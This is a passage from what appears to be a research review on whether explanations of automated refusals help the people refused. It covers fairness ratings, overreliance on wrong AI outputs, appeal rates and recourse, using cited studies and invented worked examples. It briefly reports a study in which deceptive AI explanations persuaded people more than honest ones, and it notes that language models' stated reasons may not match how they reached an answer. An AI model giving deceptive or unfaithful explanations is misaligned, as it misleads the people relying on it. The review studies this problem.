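This conflicts less with the German results than it first appears to. The tests that Binns and colleagues report compare the four styles only with one another, not with the group that saw no explanation, so they can't show whether an explanation is better than none. Henning and Langenbach made that comparison and found that giving an individual reason had a large effect, but that it mattered little whether the reason was a cause or a counterfactual. Someone who receives a single letter probably cares more about whether it contains a reason about her than about the form of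 that reason. Applicants who compare letters from several lenders may care more about the form.

Langer and Valera cite earlier studies in which explanations had no effect, mixed effects or even harmful effects on the people affected. An explanation can backfire if it reveals something people dislike. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl, 2021) describes work by Lee and colleagues in which some people thought an algorithm less fair once they understood it, because the definition of fairness it used differed from their own.

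### How much explanations add to trust

The evidence on trust is weaker. In a pilot study, Schoeffer and colleagues gave 58 people different amounts of information about refused home loans. Those who saw only the applicant's details rated the system's trustworthiness at 2.9 out of 5. The rating was 3.4 among those who also saw the factors ranked by importance, and 3.8 among those who saw counterfactuals as well. The researchers urge "utmost caution" because the sample was so small. In the larger admissions experiment by Cheng and colleagues, explanations improved people's understanding but did not change their trust.

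Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). The square of this correlation is about 0.04, so explainability would account for roughly 4% of the variation in trust.

If trust ratings followed a bell curve in two equally large groups, one with an explanation and one without, an effect of this size would mean that a random person from the first group would report more trust than a random person from the second about 61% of the time. With no effect, it would be 50%.

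The precise figure deserves little weight. A correlation doesn't show that explanations caused the trust, since people who trust a system may rate its explanations more highly. Atf and Lewis searched only for computer-science publications that mentioned both "explainability" and "trust", and kept 90 of 1,305 results. They dropped studies that didn't report the statistics they needed, and such studies may differ from the rest. They describe 30 of the 90 as measuring trust with qualitative methods such as interviews, but don't make clear how these yielded correlations. The average covers many kinds of AI system and isn't specific to people who have received a refusal.

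Another problem is that Atf and Lewis's definition of trust includes both trust that someone produces by presenting selected facts and trust that people reach after seeing all the relevant information. An applicant has good reason to be wary of the first kind and to want the second, but a single average combines them.

### From seeming fair to being fair

None of these experiments compared correct refusals with incorrect ones. Participants in the daycare case could not check whether the centres were really full. Chen and colleagues described both the human and the algorithm as highly accurate, and did not reveal whether John's camera was really damaged. Binns and colleagues wrote their explanations themselves and said they were not addressing whether explanations reflect how a system actually reached its decision. Higher ratings in these studies therefore show that an explanation made a decision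 more acceptable, but a false explanation might have had the same effect.

A better test would compare ratings of correct and mistaken decisions, as the loan applicant with the outdated file shows. Suppose that without an explanation, people rate both her mistaken refusal and a correct one at 3 out of 7. An explanation that raises both ratings to 4 makes the lender look fairer but doesn't help anyone notice the mistake. Another explanation might raise the correct refusal to 4 but lower hers to 2, because it mentions a debt she has already paid off. That explanation is much more useful to her. Yet if half the refusals were mistaken, the average rating would still be 3, and a study that measured only the average would show no effect.

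A pilot by Schoeffer and colleagues shows that fairness ratings can rise even when people object to what they learn. The researchers trained a model on a public set of home-loan decisions, and its factors included gender, which most participants considered the most inappropriate. Yet average procedural fairness was 3.3 among people who saw only the applicant's details and 3.9 among those who saw the fullest explanation. The ranking of factors put gender last, which may have reassured them. With 58 participants, the difference could also be partly due to chance.

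Some researchers treat better reactions as a goal in themselves. Langer and Valera recommend explanations partly because they can help a company keep a good image after it turns someone down. Henning and Langenbach point out that authorities benefit even from minimal reasons, which are easy to automate. These may well be real benefits, but they go to the organisation. Chen and colleagues warn that someone could design AI to seem fair while sacrificing actual fairness, with long hearings that never change the result and "faux explanations" that calm people but are untrue.

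The setting also limits what the ratings can show, because nearly all these participants judged what happened to a fictional stranger, and those who imagined being refused by five banks faced no real loss. Yurrita and colleagues chose a fictional applicant because people tend to rate decisions that favour them as fairer, which could have obscured the effects they wanted to measure. But a real applicant has a stake in the result, so an explanation might matter more to her because she needs it, or less because the refusal outweighs everything else. Ratings also don't show whether an explanation changes people's willingness to appeal, which researchers have examined separately in a court-decision study of 859 UK adults and a field experiment on declined purchases. The corresponding danger for people who use AI is that they rely on it too much.

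### Reasons as a form of respect

Defenders of explanations can reply that an organisation owes people reasons whether or not the reasons uncover a mistake. Chen and colleagues trace a version of this idea to two legal philosophers. Lon Fuller thought that a court's judgment differs from other ways of settling matters in that the affected person can take part by offering evidence and arguments. Jeremy Waldron argues that law respects people by treating them as having their own view of how a rule applies to them.

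Neither argument was originally about loan letters, but both extend to them naturally. The applicant can hardly judge how the lender's rule applies to her without knowing the rule and how the lender applied it. A lender that explains its decision also treats her as someone who can understand its reasons and respond to them, which a lender that simply refuses does not. This applies even if the refusal was correct and no explanation could help her overturn it. It also fits psychological research on voice, which finds that people value a chance to speak even when it has little influence on the result, because it shows that they are recognised as members of the community.

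This argument supports giving reasons, but it does little to support relying on fairness ratings. Citing "applicable regulations" raised the ratings without giving anyone a reason they could respond to. A false explanation could raise them too, and it would be disrespectful even if it pleased the applicant. Fuller and Waldron were also concerned with people's chance to argue back, which a letter alone doesn't provide. Participants gave low ratings to Kim's chance to be heard, which suggests they noticed it was missing.

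An honest explanation may make someone feel less respected. When Binns and colleagues interviewed 19 people about their cases, one complained that the system was "just simply reducing a human being to a percentage". Another joked that an automated refusal of a promotion "really makes you feel like a valued employee". If a lender judges applicants mainly by what similar people did in the past, saying so could make applicants rate it as less fair, but the argument from respect would still require the lender to tell them.

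## Do explanations lead lay people to accept wrong outputs?

Explanations often make people more likely to accept an AI system's output, whether it is right or wrong. For wrong outputs, the increase is usually modest, and some experiments find none. Explanations help people catch errors mainly when they make the output easy to check.

### How researchers measure overreliance

Overreliance means accepting wrong AI outputs. Researchers measure it by counting how often people follow the AI on cases it gets wrong, with and without an explanation. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) calls the opposite mistake, rejecting a correct output, disuse. The survey also distinguishes reliance, a behavior, from trust, an attitude. Someone can report little trust in a system and still follow it.

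Average accuracy can hide overreliance. In an invented example, a loan officer reviews 100 applications with the help of a score that is correct for 80 and wrong for 20.

| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a correct score | 60 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Follows a wrong score | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Decides correctly overall | 72 of 100 | 72 of 100 |

The loan officer's accuracy stays at 72%, but overreliance rises from 40% to 60%. Researchers who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the explanation made no difference, although four more applicants get a wrong decision that the officer would otherwise have caught.

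### A transparent model whose mistakes people missed

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk, that tested whether people who understand a model notice when it goes wrong. Participants estimated the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a model that, like the loan rule, multiplied each feature by a fixed amount and added up the results. The model used either two features or eight, and the screen either showed the fixed amounts or hid them. All versions gave the same prediction for nearly every flat.

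People who saw the two-feature model with its amounts shown were best at predicting its output. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with its amounts hidden, even though following it more closely would have improved their estimates.

The researchers also included two flats with odd layouts, one of which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, or $1,050,000 in total for this flat. People who could see the $350,000 figure corrected the model's price less than people who could not. The same happened in a second experiment, in which the researchers cut all prices to a tenth in case New York prices had confused people. The other odd flat was a real one with two bathrooms. People who saw the amounts estimated its sale price less accurately than people who didn't, and people who had no model did best.

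Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra figures distracted people from the strange layout. Two later experiments support this. When a note on the screen pointed out that a flat was unusual, the disadvantage of the transparent model essentially disappeared. People with the transparent model also corrected its mistakes better if they had made their own estimate before seeing the model. The evidence shows that someone can predict a model well and still miss a mistake when everything needed to spot it is on the screen. But the evidence about mistakes comes from only two flats, one of them invented, so it doesn't show that transparency generally makes people worse at catching errors.

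### AI advice with and without reasons

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) compared decisions made with no AI, with an AI prediction alone, and with a prediction and an explanation. Their 300 participants judged either whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Each explanation was a short rule whose conditions were enough to determine the prediction, whatever the other details. For the refused loan applicant, such a rule might be "an income of 30 or less and any debt at all leads to refusal".

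The AI's predictions made people more accurate at predicting incomes but not reoffending. Adding explanations in the form of rules did not reliably improve accuracy in either task. It also didn't change how often people followed the AI, so explanations neither increased nor reduced overreliance in this experiment. Of the 100 people who saw predictions alone, 10 were more accurate than the AI, compared with 4 of the 100 who also saw explanations.

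The comparison with AI predictions alone is essential. In the income task, people with explanations clearly outperformed people with no AI, and without a group that saw only predictions, the researchers could easily have credited the explanations for a gain that came from the predictions. *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023) also studied reoffending, with 559 participants. Feature attributions and counterfactuals each had some benefits, but neither improved all three of accuracy, fairness and reliability.

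### Fluent explanations from language models

Language models usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. These reasons present the answer as right but may not describe how the model reached it. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a convincing explanation can hide this mismatch and make a wrong answer look correct.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional AI system. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

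| What participants saw | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The high agreement with wrong answers in the first row is partly due to the questions, which the researchers chose because most people get them wrong. Adding an explanation increased agreement with both correct and wrong answers. Average accuracy still rose, from 44.5% to 47.7%, so this is a real example of the problem in the invented table. When the answer was wrong, adding an explanation also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%.

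Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, revisited the 2021 comparison using explanations written in prose instead of rules. They asked 320 people to predict incomes or whether students would pass a course, and had GPT-4o explain an AI's predictions in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the AI more often when they got neutral explanations than when they saw its predictions alone, but none of the styles improved their accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones. Extremely persuasive explanations increased reliance less than neutral ones did, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off.

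In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), participants judged AI answers to science and mathematics problems that most of them could not solve themselves. The problems came from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants accepted 54% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 58% when they saw an argument that the answer was right. Each figure comes from only about 100 judgements, so the difference could easily be chance. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the paper calls "false trust", was highest among people who saw no explanation, yet the paper concludes that explanations increased it.

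In 83% of cases, participants said that the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for the model's actual reasoning text. But a different model had written those arguments afterwards, so they couldn't have been a record of how the first model reached its answer.

Not every recent experiment finds that explanations do harm. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations improved overall performance but did not help people tell good advice from bad.

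The results are worse when explanations are meant to deceive. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), 1,192 people judged whether news headlines were true. Deceptive AI explanations persuaded them more than either honest explanations or deceptive labels without explanations did.

### When explanations make errors cheap to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and Jörke, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against what they stand to gain from it, so overreliance is not an inevitable flaw in human thinking.

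Suppose the loan officer believes that one score in ten is wrong, that accepting a wrong score costs her the equivalent of €200, and that reading the explanation would reveal half of the errors. Reading is then worth 0.1 × 0.5 × €200 = €10 per application. If it takes €15 worth of effort, she does better to accept the score unread. The explanation will change her behaviour only if it takes less effort to check or reveals more of the errors. A fluent paragraph may do neither, and may also persuade her that errors are rarer than they are. A more accurate system gives her even less reason to read, because if only one score in a hundred were wrong, reading would be worth €1.

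Vasconcelos and Jörke tested the account by having people find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. They varied how hard it was to check the AI's answers and how much people gained by checking, and found that explanations reduced overreliance under some conditions.

Kim and colleagues' experiment fits this account. Three of their 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. A reader can catch this by comparing the two numbers. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions at random, so those questions may have differed in other ways.

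Links to sources also reduced overreliance, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the AI's answer was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't open any. Those who clicked may already have been more careful.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest benefit from explanations, in a study using logic questions from the American law school admission test. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its answer found the right one 27.5% of the time, compared with 47.5% for people who also saw a language model's explanation. The explanations also made people more likely to follow the AI when it was right. As a result, people who saw explanations had an overall accuracy of 72.5%, higher than the AI's 60%. Each group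 had only 20 people, and the paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for recovery from errors, which looks like a copying mistake.

The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, where people had to work out the missing part of a pattern. People with explanations recovered from only 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups could be due to chance. In a related experiment, explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. One plausible reason is that readers can check a written argument line by line against the wording of a logic question, but they have to match a description of a pattern to shapes.

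Arguments against an answer can also make errors easier to find. In the exam experiment, people who saw arguments for and against each answer accepted 47% of the wrong ones, the lowest share of any group, though again the numbers were small. In an exploratory analysis, *Confirmation bias* (2025) also found that when a language model's own guess was wrong, people who read its arguments for both possible answers were more accurate than people who read no arguments.

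### People often leave explanations unread

An explanation that makes an output easy to check doesn't help people who never look at it. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes experiments by the economist Alex Chan in which participants acted as loan officers and decided how to allocate a real $10,000 loan between two unemployed borrowers, one of whom an AI had classed as high risk. About 80% chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they had the option.

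Participants who earned more if the loan was repaid were especially likely to avoid an explanation that might reveal the influence of race or gender. This extra avoidance almost disappeared when the researcher replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones. Participants seem to have been avoiding an uncomfortable choice between money and fairness. A loan officer reviewing a refused application might have the same motive, though the applicant does not.

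### What carries over to decision subjects

An applicant can be harmed when someone else relies too much on the AI. If she asks for a human review, the loan officer handling her case may read a fluent defence of the refusal. Training may help the officer resist it, but perhaps not much. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people recruited online followed wrong AI suggestions more often than trained tutors did in several conditions, but the two groups did not reliably differ when the AI supported its suggestions with written reasoning alone.

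For the applicant, the mistake would be to believe a wrong refusal. She has more reason than most participants to doubt the result, because it went against her. But she rarely finds out whether a refusal was correct, and such feedback can strongly affect whether people accept wrong answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a language model that argued for either right or wrong answers. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the wrong model persuaded participants 48% of the time and the right one 38%. The study tested persuasive conversations rather than explanations of decisions, but a refused applicant's situation is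 closer to that of the group without feedback.

Her knowledge of her own circumstances gives her an advantage that most of these participants lacked. If a letter mentioned the debt she has already paid off, she would spot the mistake in seconds, while a loan officer would have to investigate. She would find it much harder to detect a flaw in the rule itself, such as too much weight on debt.

Chan's second experiment suggests that people don't always see how useful such knowledge is. Participants considered a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. They said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent the gap earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap was the reason for the label, the label was probably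 wrong. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when the researcher walked them through this logic, in which case it increased by 23.7%.

Those participants judged someone else's loan, and applicants may find the connection more obvious in their own cases. A lender could still make it explicit by listing the figures it used and adding, "Are these correct? If your debt is lower than 10, this decision may be wrong."

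Few experiments include the people affected by decisions made with AI advice. *Impact of Algorithmic Decision Making on Human Behavior* (Erlei, Awounang Nekdem and colleagues, 2020) included them in a bargaining game. One player proposed how to split a dollar, and if the other rejected the offer, both got nothing. Some proposers could consult an AI system about which offers were likely to succeed. Explanations led these proposers to consult the system more but seemed to make them less willing to follow its advice. Players on the other side demanded more money once they learned about the system. Explaining it to them made it seem less unfair, but their average demand still rose by 2.2 cents, compared with 2.4 cents without the explanation. Unlike these players, a refused applicant can't demand a better offer in this way.

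None of these experiments measured how often people accept a wrong refusal of their own application. Researchers could measure this by asking people for their real details, refusing some of them on the basis of an altered figure, and counting how many notice the error with and without an explanation. They would also have to count objections to correct refusals, because if a letter led everyone to object, they would challenge every wrong refusal without being any better at telling wrong refusals from correct ones.

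## Are people given an explanation more or less likely to appeal?

In the few experiments on this question, people who got an explanation were usually less inclined to appeal or complain. That may mean fewer people pursued hopeless cases, or more people gave up on good ones. It is mostly unclear which, because researchers have rarely compared wrong refusals with correct ones.

One participant in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study of attitudes to AI decisions, thought that "you need the explanation to make the appeal". Another comment was that someone given an explanation "might realize that there is no reason" to appeal. Policy debates have tended to stress the first idea. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed written submissions from organisations including Microsoft and an Australian information regulator, and found that they treated explanation as something people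 need before they can contest a decision. But an explanation might also persuade someone with a good case not to appeal.

### Losing a court case decided with AI

In November 2026, University College Dublin's business school and Trinity College Dublin reported the results of an experiment with 859 UK adults. Participants imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked (a process explanation), some read how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and the rest got no explanation.

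In ResponseSource's press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, the average intention to appeal on a seven-point scale was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with a process explanation and 4.33 with an outcome explanation. Both averages with an explanation are above the midpoint of 4, so people who read one still leaned towards appealing, but less strongly than people who didn't.

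Explanations also raised trust. Participants' confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22, and their emotional confidence in it rose from 2.72 to 3.60.

The process explanation, which describes how the AI works in general, lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the 0.93 points for an explanation of the actual recommendation. The process explanation is the same for every litigant, so nobody can learn from it whether the ruling in their own case was right. Most of the drop therefore probably had little to do with people learning that their case was weak.

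The researchers' analysis of trust fits this reading. They found that explanations raised trust mainly by making the process seem fairer, and above all more respectful. Respect accounted for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. A court shows respect by explaining its decision, even if the decision is wrong.

The release doesn't report how widely the answers varied or how many people would have appealed, so we can't tell from the 0.8-point drop how many fewer people would appeal. Participants also only had to say whether they would appeal, whereas a real appeal takes time and often money. The release doesn't describe any comparison between sound and mistaken rulings.

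### One extra sentence after a declined purchase

Tomaino, Abdulhalim and colleagues (2022), in *Denied by an (unexplainable) algorithm*, worked with an online shopping platform to study what customers did after a refusal. The platform's algorithm blocked purchases when buyers appeared to have too little money in their accounts, but sometimes let highly trusted customers go ahead on the assumption that they would soon top up.

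*How to Appease Your Customers After Your Algorithm Rejects Them*, the researchers' own summary in INSEAD Knowledge, reports that the experiment covered 16,399 declined purchases averaging about $164. The standard message gave "customer-related issues" as the reason. For every seventh declined purchase, the company added a purpose explanation: "Company blocks such purchases to ensure the financial well-being of our customers."

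Every customer who got only the standard message contacted customer support. Customers who also got the extra sentence were 7.4% less likely to do so, which comes to roughly 170 fewer contacts across the approximately 2,340 purchases for which they received it. Support staff also closed these customers' enquiries nearly two hours sooner on average, and the customers were no less likely to complete their purchases.

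This is better evidence than stated intentions, but contacting support isn't always an appeal. A customer might ask how to pay without thinking the company had made a mistake. The 100% contact rate is also surprisingly high, and INSEAD Knowledge doesn't explain it.

*Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm*, a later summary from the Marketing Science Institute, describes the experiment's standard message as "placebic", meaning that it looks like a reason but contains no information. The experiment therefore shows that a statement of purpose quietens customers more than an empty reason does, but not how it compares with giving no reason at all.

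The steady completion rate suggests that most customers who didn't write to the company lost nothing. Someone who was short of money could add some and try again without writing. But a customer whose balance the algorithm had misjudged would need the company to correct the error, and neither message mentioned balances. If there were only a few such customers, their lost purchases would hardly have changed the completion rate.

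The researchers followed this up with laboratory experiments that measured satisfaction more than complaints. In one, an algorithm appeared to fail participants on a test of visual perception. Among participants who could retake the test, those who had been told where they went wrong were more likely to do so, and were more satisfied than those who got a purpose explanation or no explanation. When nobody could retake the test, a purpose explanation satisfied people as much as an account of their mistakes, and both satisfied them more than no explanation.

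People therefore value specific reasons over a statement of purpose when they can use those reasons. A refused loan applicant who can appeal has something like a second chance, so she would probably prefer specific reasons too. If the lender never tells her she can appeal, a statement that it aims to lend responsibly may satisfy her just as well.

In another experiment, researchers unexpectedly added extra questions at the end. They gave some participants no explanation, told others that the questions served a scientific aim, and told a third group that they had been singled out to do more work without extra pay. People liked the scientific reason best, but even the unfair reason satisfied them more than no reason. Those given the unfair reason may still have been more willing to object, since they had something definite to object to, but INSEAD Knowledge doesn't report whether they were.

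In the last experiment, all participants learned the purpose of the extra questions. Some also read a plain account of how the algorithm had chosen them, and others read that it was "a complicated black-box algorithm which cannot be explained". The black-box wording scored lowest on both fairness and satisfaction. The plain account scored no better than the purpose alone, so a company could do as well by not mentioning its method as by describing it, and better than by saying that the method can't be explained. A summary of an earlier version, *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* (2020), also reports that people saw purpose explanations as fair even when the algorithm's method was unfair.

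According to a later abstract of *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm*, purpose explanations leave out information that "might help customers reverse" a refusal. The researchers acknowledge that their findings might offer "less forthcoming firms a transparency workaround". They still recommend purpose explanations to companies that can't or won't describe their algorithms.

### When fewer appeals are a good thing

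The number of appeals alone is weak evidence of whether an explanation helped. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 200 of them wrongly, meaning that the lender's own rule, applied to correct data, would have approved their loans. Without an explanation, half of all the people refused appeal. A soothing explanation lowers the appeal rate to 40% for everyone. An informative explanation raises it to 60% among people wrongly refused and lowers it to 20% among the rest.

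| Explanation (invented figures) | Appeals against wrong refusals | Appeals against correct refusals | All appeals | Share of appeals that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 of 200 | 400 of 800 | 500 | 20% |
| Soothing | 80 of 200 | 320 of 800 | 400 | 20% |
| Informative | 120 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 280 | 43% |

Both explanations reduce the lender's workload. The soothing one leaves 20 more errors unchallenged than no explanation would. The informative one leads people to challenge 20 more errors and saves 240 people from filing appeals they would have lost. Reviewers with 280 cases instead of 500 can spend longer on each, so they may catch more of the errors that reach them.

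The lender couldn't tell from the number of appeals which explanation was informative. If 28% of people appealed regardless of whether their refusal was wrong, there would also be 280 appeals, but only 56 would concern wrong refusals. The success rate can also mislead. If a discouraging letter led only 60 people with wrong refusals and 40 with correct ones to appeal, and reviewers always reached the right answer, 60% of appeals would succeed. That would be the highest rate so far, but 140 of the 200 wrong refusals would go unchallenged.

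A better measure is the number of successful appeals per 1,000 refusals. If the lender assigned explanations at random, each group would contain about the same share of wrong refusals, and more successful appeals in a group would mean more errors corrected. With perfect reviewers, the figures in the table would be 100, 80 and 120. The shopping platform could similarly have counted the blocked purchases that staff later found to be mistakes, but INSEAD Knowledge doesn't report such a count.

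This arithmetic is too harsh because it counts an appeal against a correct refusal as pure waste. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices between automated hiring systems. The researchers independently varied each system's error rate, explanation and right to appeal, along with other features. They concluded that applicants value procedure partly for its own sake, and that better performance doesn't replace a right applicants can use.

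### An experiment that varied whether the refusal was wrong

*Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (John-Mathews, 2021) comes closest to the comparison that the other experiments lack. In June 2020, 800 people from a consumer panel, in eight groups of 100, imagined that an AI system had refused them a 26-month loan of €1,500.

Half the groups read about a system that used gender as an input. The case came from a real credit dataset, and John-Mathews chose a woman whom the system would have accepted if she had been a man. The other half read about a system that didn't use gender. Within each half, one group got no explanation, and the others got a full table of points, a feature attribution or two counterfactual explanations. According to one of the counterfactuals, the bank would have approved a loan repaid in under 12 months.

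John-Mathews then asked whether people wished to contest the decision.

| Explanation | Wished to contest the discriminatory refusal | Wished to contest the other refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | Not reported |
| Table of points | 55% | 39% |
| Feature attribution | 66% | 43% |
| Counterfactual | 37% | 20% |

People in all three groups objected more often to the discriminatory version, but probably not mainly because of the explanations. The counterfactual explanations were identical in both versions, since a borrower can't be expected to change her gender, so they can't have caused the 17-point gap in the last row. The most likely cause is the introduction, which listed "Gender: Female" among the bank's data only in the discriminatory version. If the introduction had the same effect in the other two groups, the feature attribution added only about 6 points to the gap, and the table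 of points added nothing.

John-Mathews reports that none of these three differences was statistically significant, which is odd because differences this large between groups of 100 normally would be. The percentages may come from fewer people, but John-Mathews doesn't explain the discrepancy. The experiment also can't show whether any explanation was better than none at helping people tell the discriminatory refusal from the non-discriminatory one, because there is no figure for people who got no explanation of the non-discriminatory refusal.

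The table of points also didn't match the decision. In the version printed in the paper's appendix, a woman gets 37 points for her gender and a man gets 39. The borrower's points add up to 243, above the 210 needed for a loan, but the text below the table gives her total as 201 and the loan as refused. If participants saw this version, they had a much bigger mistake to find than the two-point difference for gender. The paper doesn't mention whether anyone noticed.

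The clearest result is that people who read counterfactual explanations objected less. When the loan refusal was discriminatory, 38% of them wrote a negative comment, compared with 55% of those who got no explanation. Fewer also wanted to contest the decision (37% against 58%), although that difference was not statistically significant. The counterfactuals directed attention to the size and length of the loan and did not mention gender.

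If we apply the percentages to the invented lender's 200 wrong and 800 correct refusals, people given feature attributions would contest 132 of the wrong refusals and 344 of the correct ones, or 476 in total. People given counterfactuals would contest 74 and 160, or 234 in total. With counterfactuals, the lender would have about half as many appeals to handle, but 58 more wrong refusals would go unchallenged. Real numbers would certainly differ, since far more people want to contest a decision than do so.

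John-Mathews concludes more broadly that if a company, such as a bank, tries several explanations on its customers and keeps the one that produces the fewest complaints, it will tend to pick one that hides discrimination, even if nobody there intends this. On the shopping platform, such a test would have favoured the sentence about customers' financial well-being.

Education also affected who objected. Among people with higher education who saw the table of points or the feature attribution, 78% wanted to contest the discriminatory refusal and 47% the other refusal. Among people without higher education, the figures were 36% and 32%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Critics without higher education were also more likely to object to the algorithm in general rather than a detail of how it worked (43%, compared with 17% of critics with higher education). They may have disliked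 the refusal just as much but not connected it with the entry for gender. An explanation could therefore increase justified appeals overall without helping the people who find it hardest to challenge a bank.

### How often people appeal real refusals

Real appeal rates can be far below the invented 50%. Some of the best figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that many older Americans choose instead of the government's traditional Medicare. These plans often require prior authorization, the insurer's approval of a treatment in advance.

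Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in 2024 and denied 4.1 million requests in whole or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* by KFF, an American health-policy research organisation. Only 11.5% of the denials were appealed, up from 7.5% in 2019, but 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. The success rate was similar in previous years, according to the American Hospital Association's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026). In traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorization for far fewer services, the appeal rate was lower, at 6.4% in 2022.

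For every 1,000 denials in Medicare Advantage, there were 115 appeals, of which about 93 succeeded. The other 885 denials were not appealed. If one in five of those would have been overturned, appealing them all would have led to another 177 reversals, nearly twice as many as patients won.

These figures can't show what share of all denials were wrong. Patients may appeal mainly when they have a strong case, so most of the denials that nobody appealed could be sound. Or many patients with strong cases may never appeal. An insurer or regulator could find out by reviewing a random sample of the unappealed denials.

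An overturned denial wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the doctor may have sent paperwork with the appeal that was missing from the original request. The figures also combine denials made by people with any made with the help of software, and KFF doesn't compare patients who got better and worse explanations. Still, even a small effect on appeals could change many outcomes. If a sentence about purpose reduced these appeals by 7.4%, as it did support contacts on the shopping platform, insurers would receive about 35,000 fewer a year. If those appeals would have succeeded as often as the rest, about 28,000 more denials would stand.

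The reasons insurers state for denying claims sometimes contain almost no information. In the health-insurance marketplaces created by the Affordable Care Act, insurers denied just under one in five in-network claims in 2024. Becker's' *10 ACA insurers with the highest claim denial rates* reports that the largest category of reasons in the official data, at 36%, was an unspecified "other". Patients may have received more detail than the government did, but the public data does little to explain why insurers refuse claims.

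People also fail to appeal for reasons unrelated to how well they understand the decision. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey by Myers West of people whose posts social media platforms had removed. In the survey, 230 people had appealed and 245 had not. Some of the 245 didn't know how to appeal, and others expected no reply. Neither a feature attribution nor a counterfactual would have helped with either problem. Two lines in a refusal letter could help with both, by giving the address for appeals and the share of past appeals that succeeded. For a Medicare Advantage patient, that share would be about four in five.

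## Can people use an explanation to get a better result next time?

Explanations can help people plan a successful second application, but an explanation that names one exact change can also make them miss a quicker route. The most relevant experiments asked people to plan for imaginary applicants, so they can't show how often real refused applicants follow such advice or whether it works for them.

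### How software finds the nearest approval

Most research on recourse uses counterfactual explanations. To compute one, software usually searches for the smallest change that would turn a refusal into an approval. Let x be the figures in the refused loan applicant's file, an income of 30 and a debt of 10. The software looks for another set of figures, x′, that solves this problem:

minimise d(x, x′), provided that f(x′) = approve

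Here f is the lender's decision rule and d is the distance between the two sets of figures. The software doesn't need access to the inner workings of f, because it can submit changed applications and check which ones pass.

The answer depends on how the software measures distance. L1 distance adds up the sizes of the changes, so raising income by 2 and cutting debt by 5 gives a distance of 7. L2 distance is the length of a straight line from the original values to the new ones, which for the same changes is √(2² + 5²), or about 5.4.

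| New application | Score | L1 distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 34, debt 10 | 15 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Income 33.45, debt 8.62 | 15 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Income 32, debt 5 | 15 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Income 30, debt 0 | 15 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

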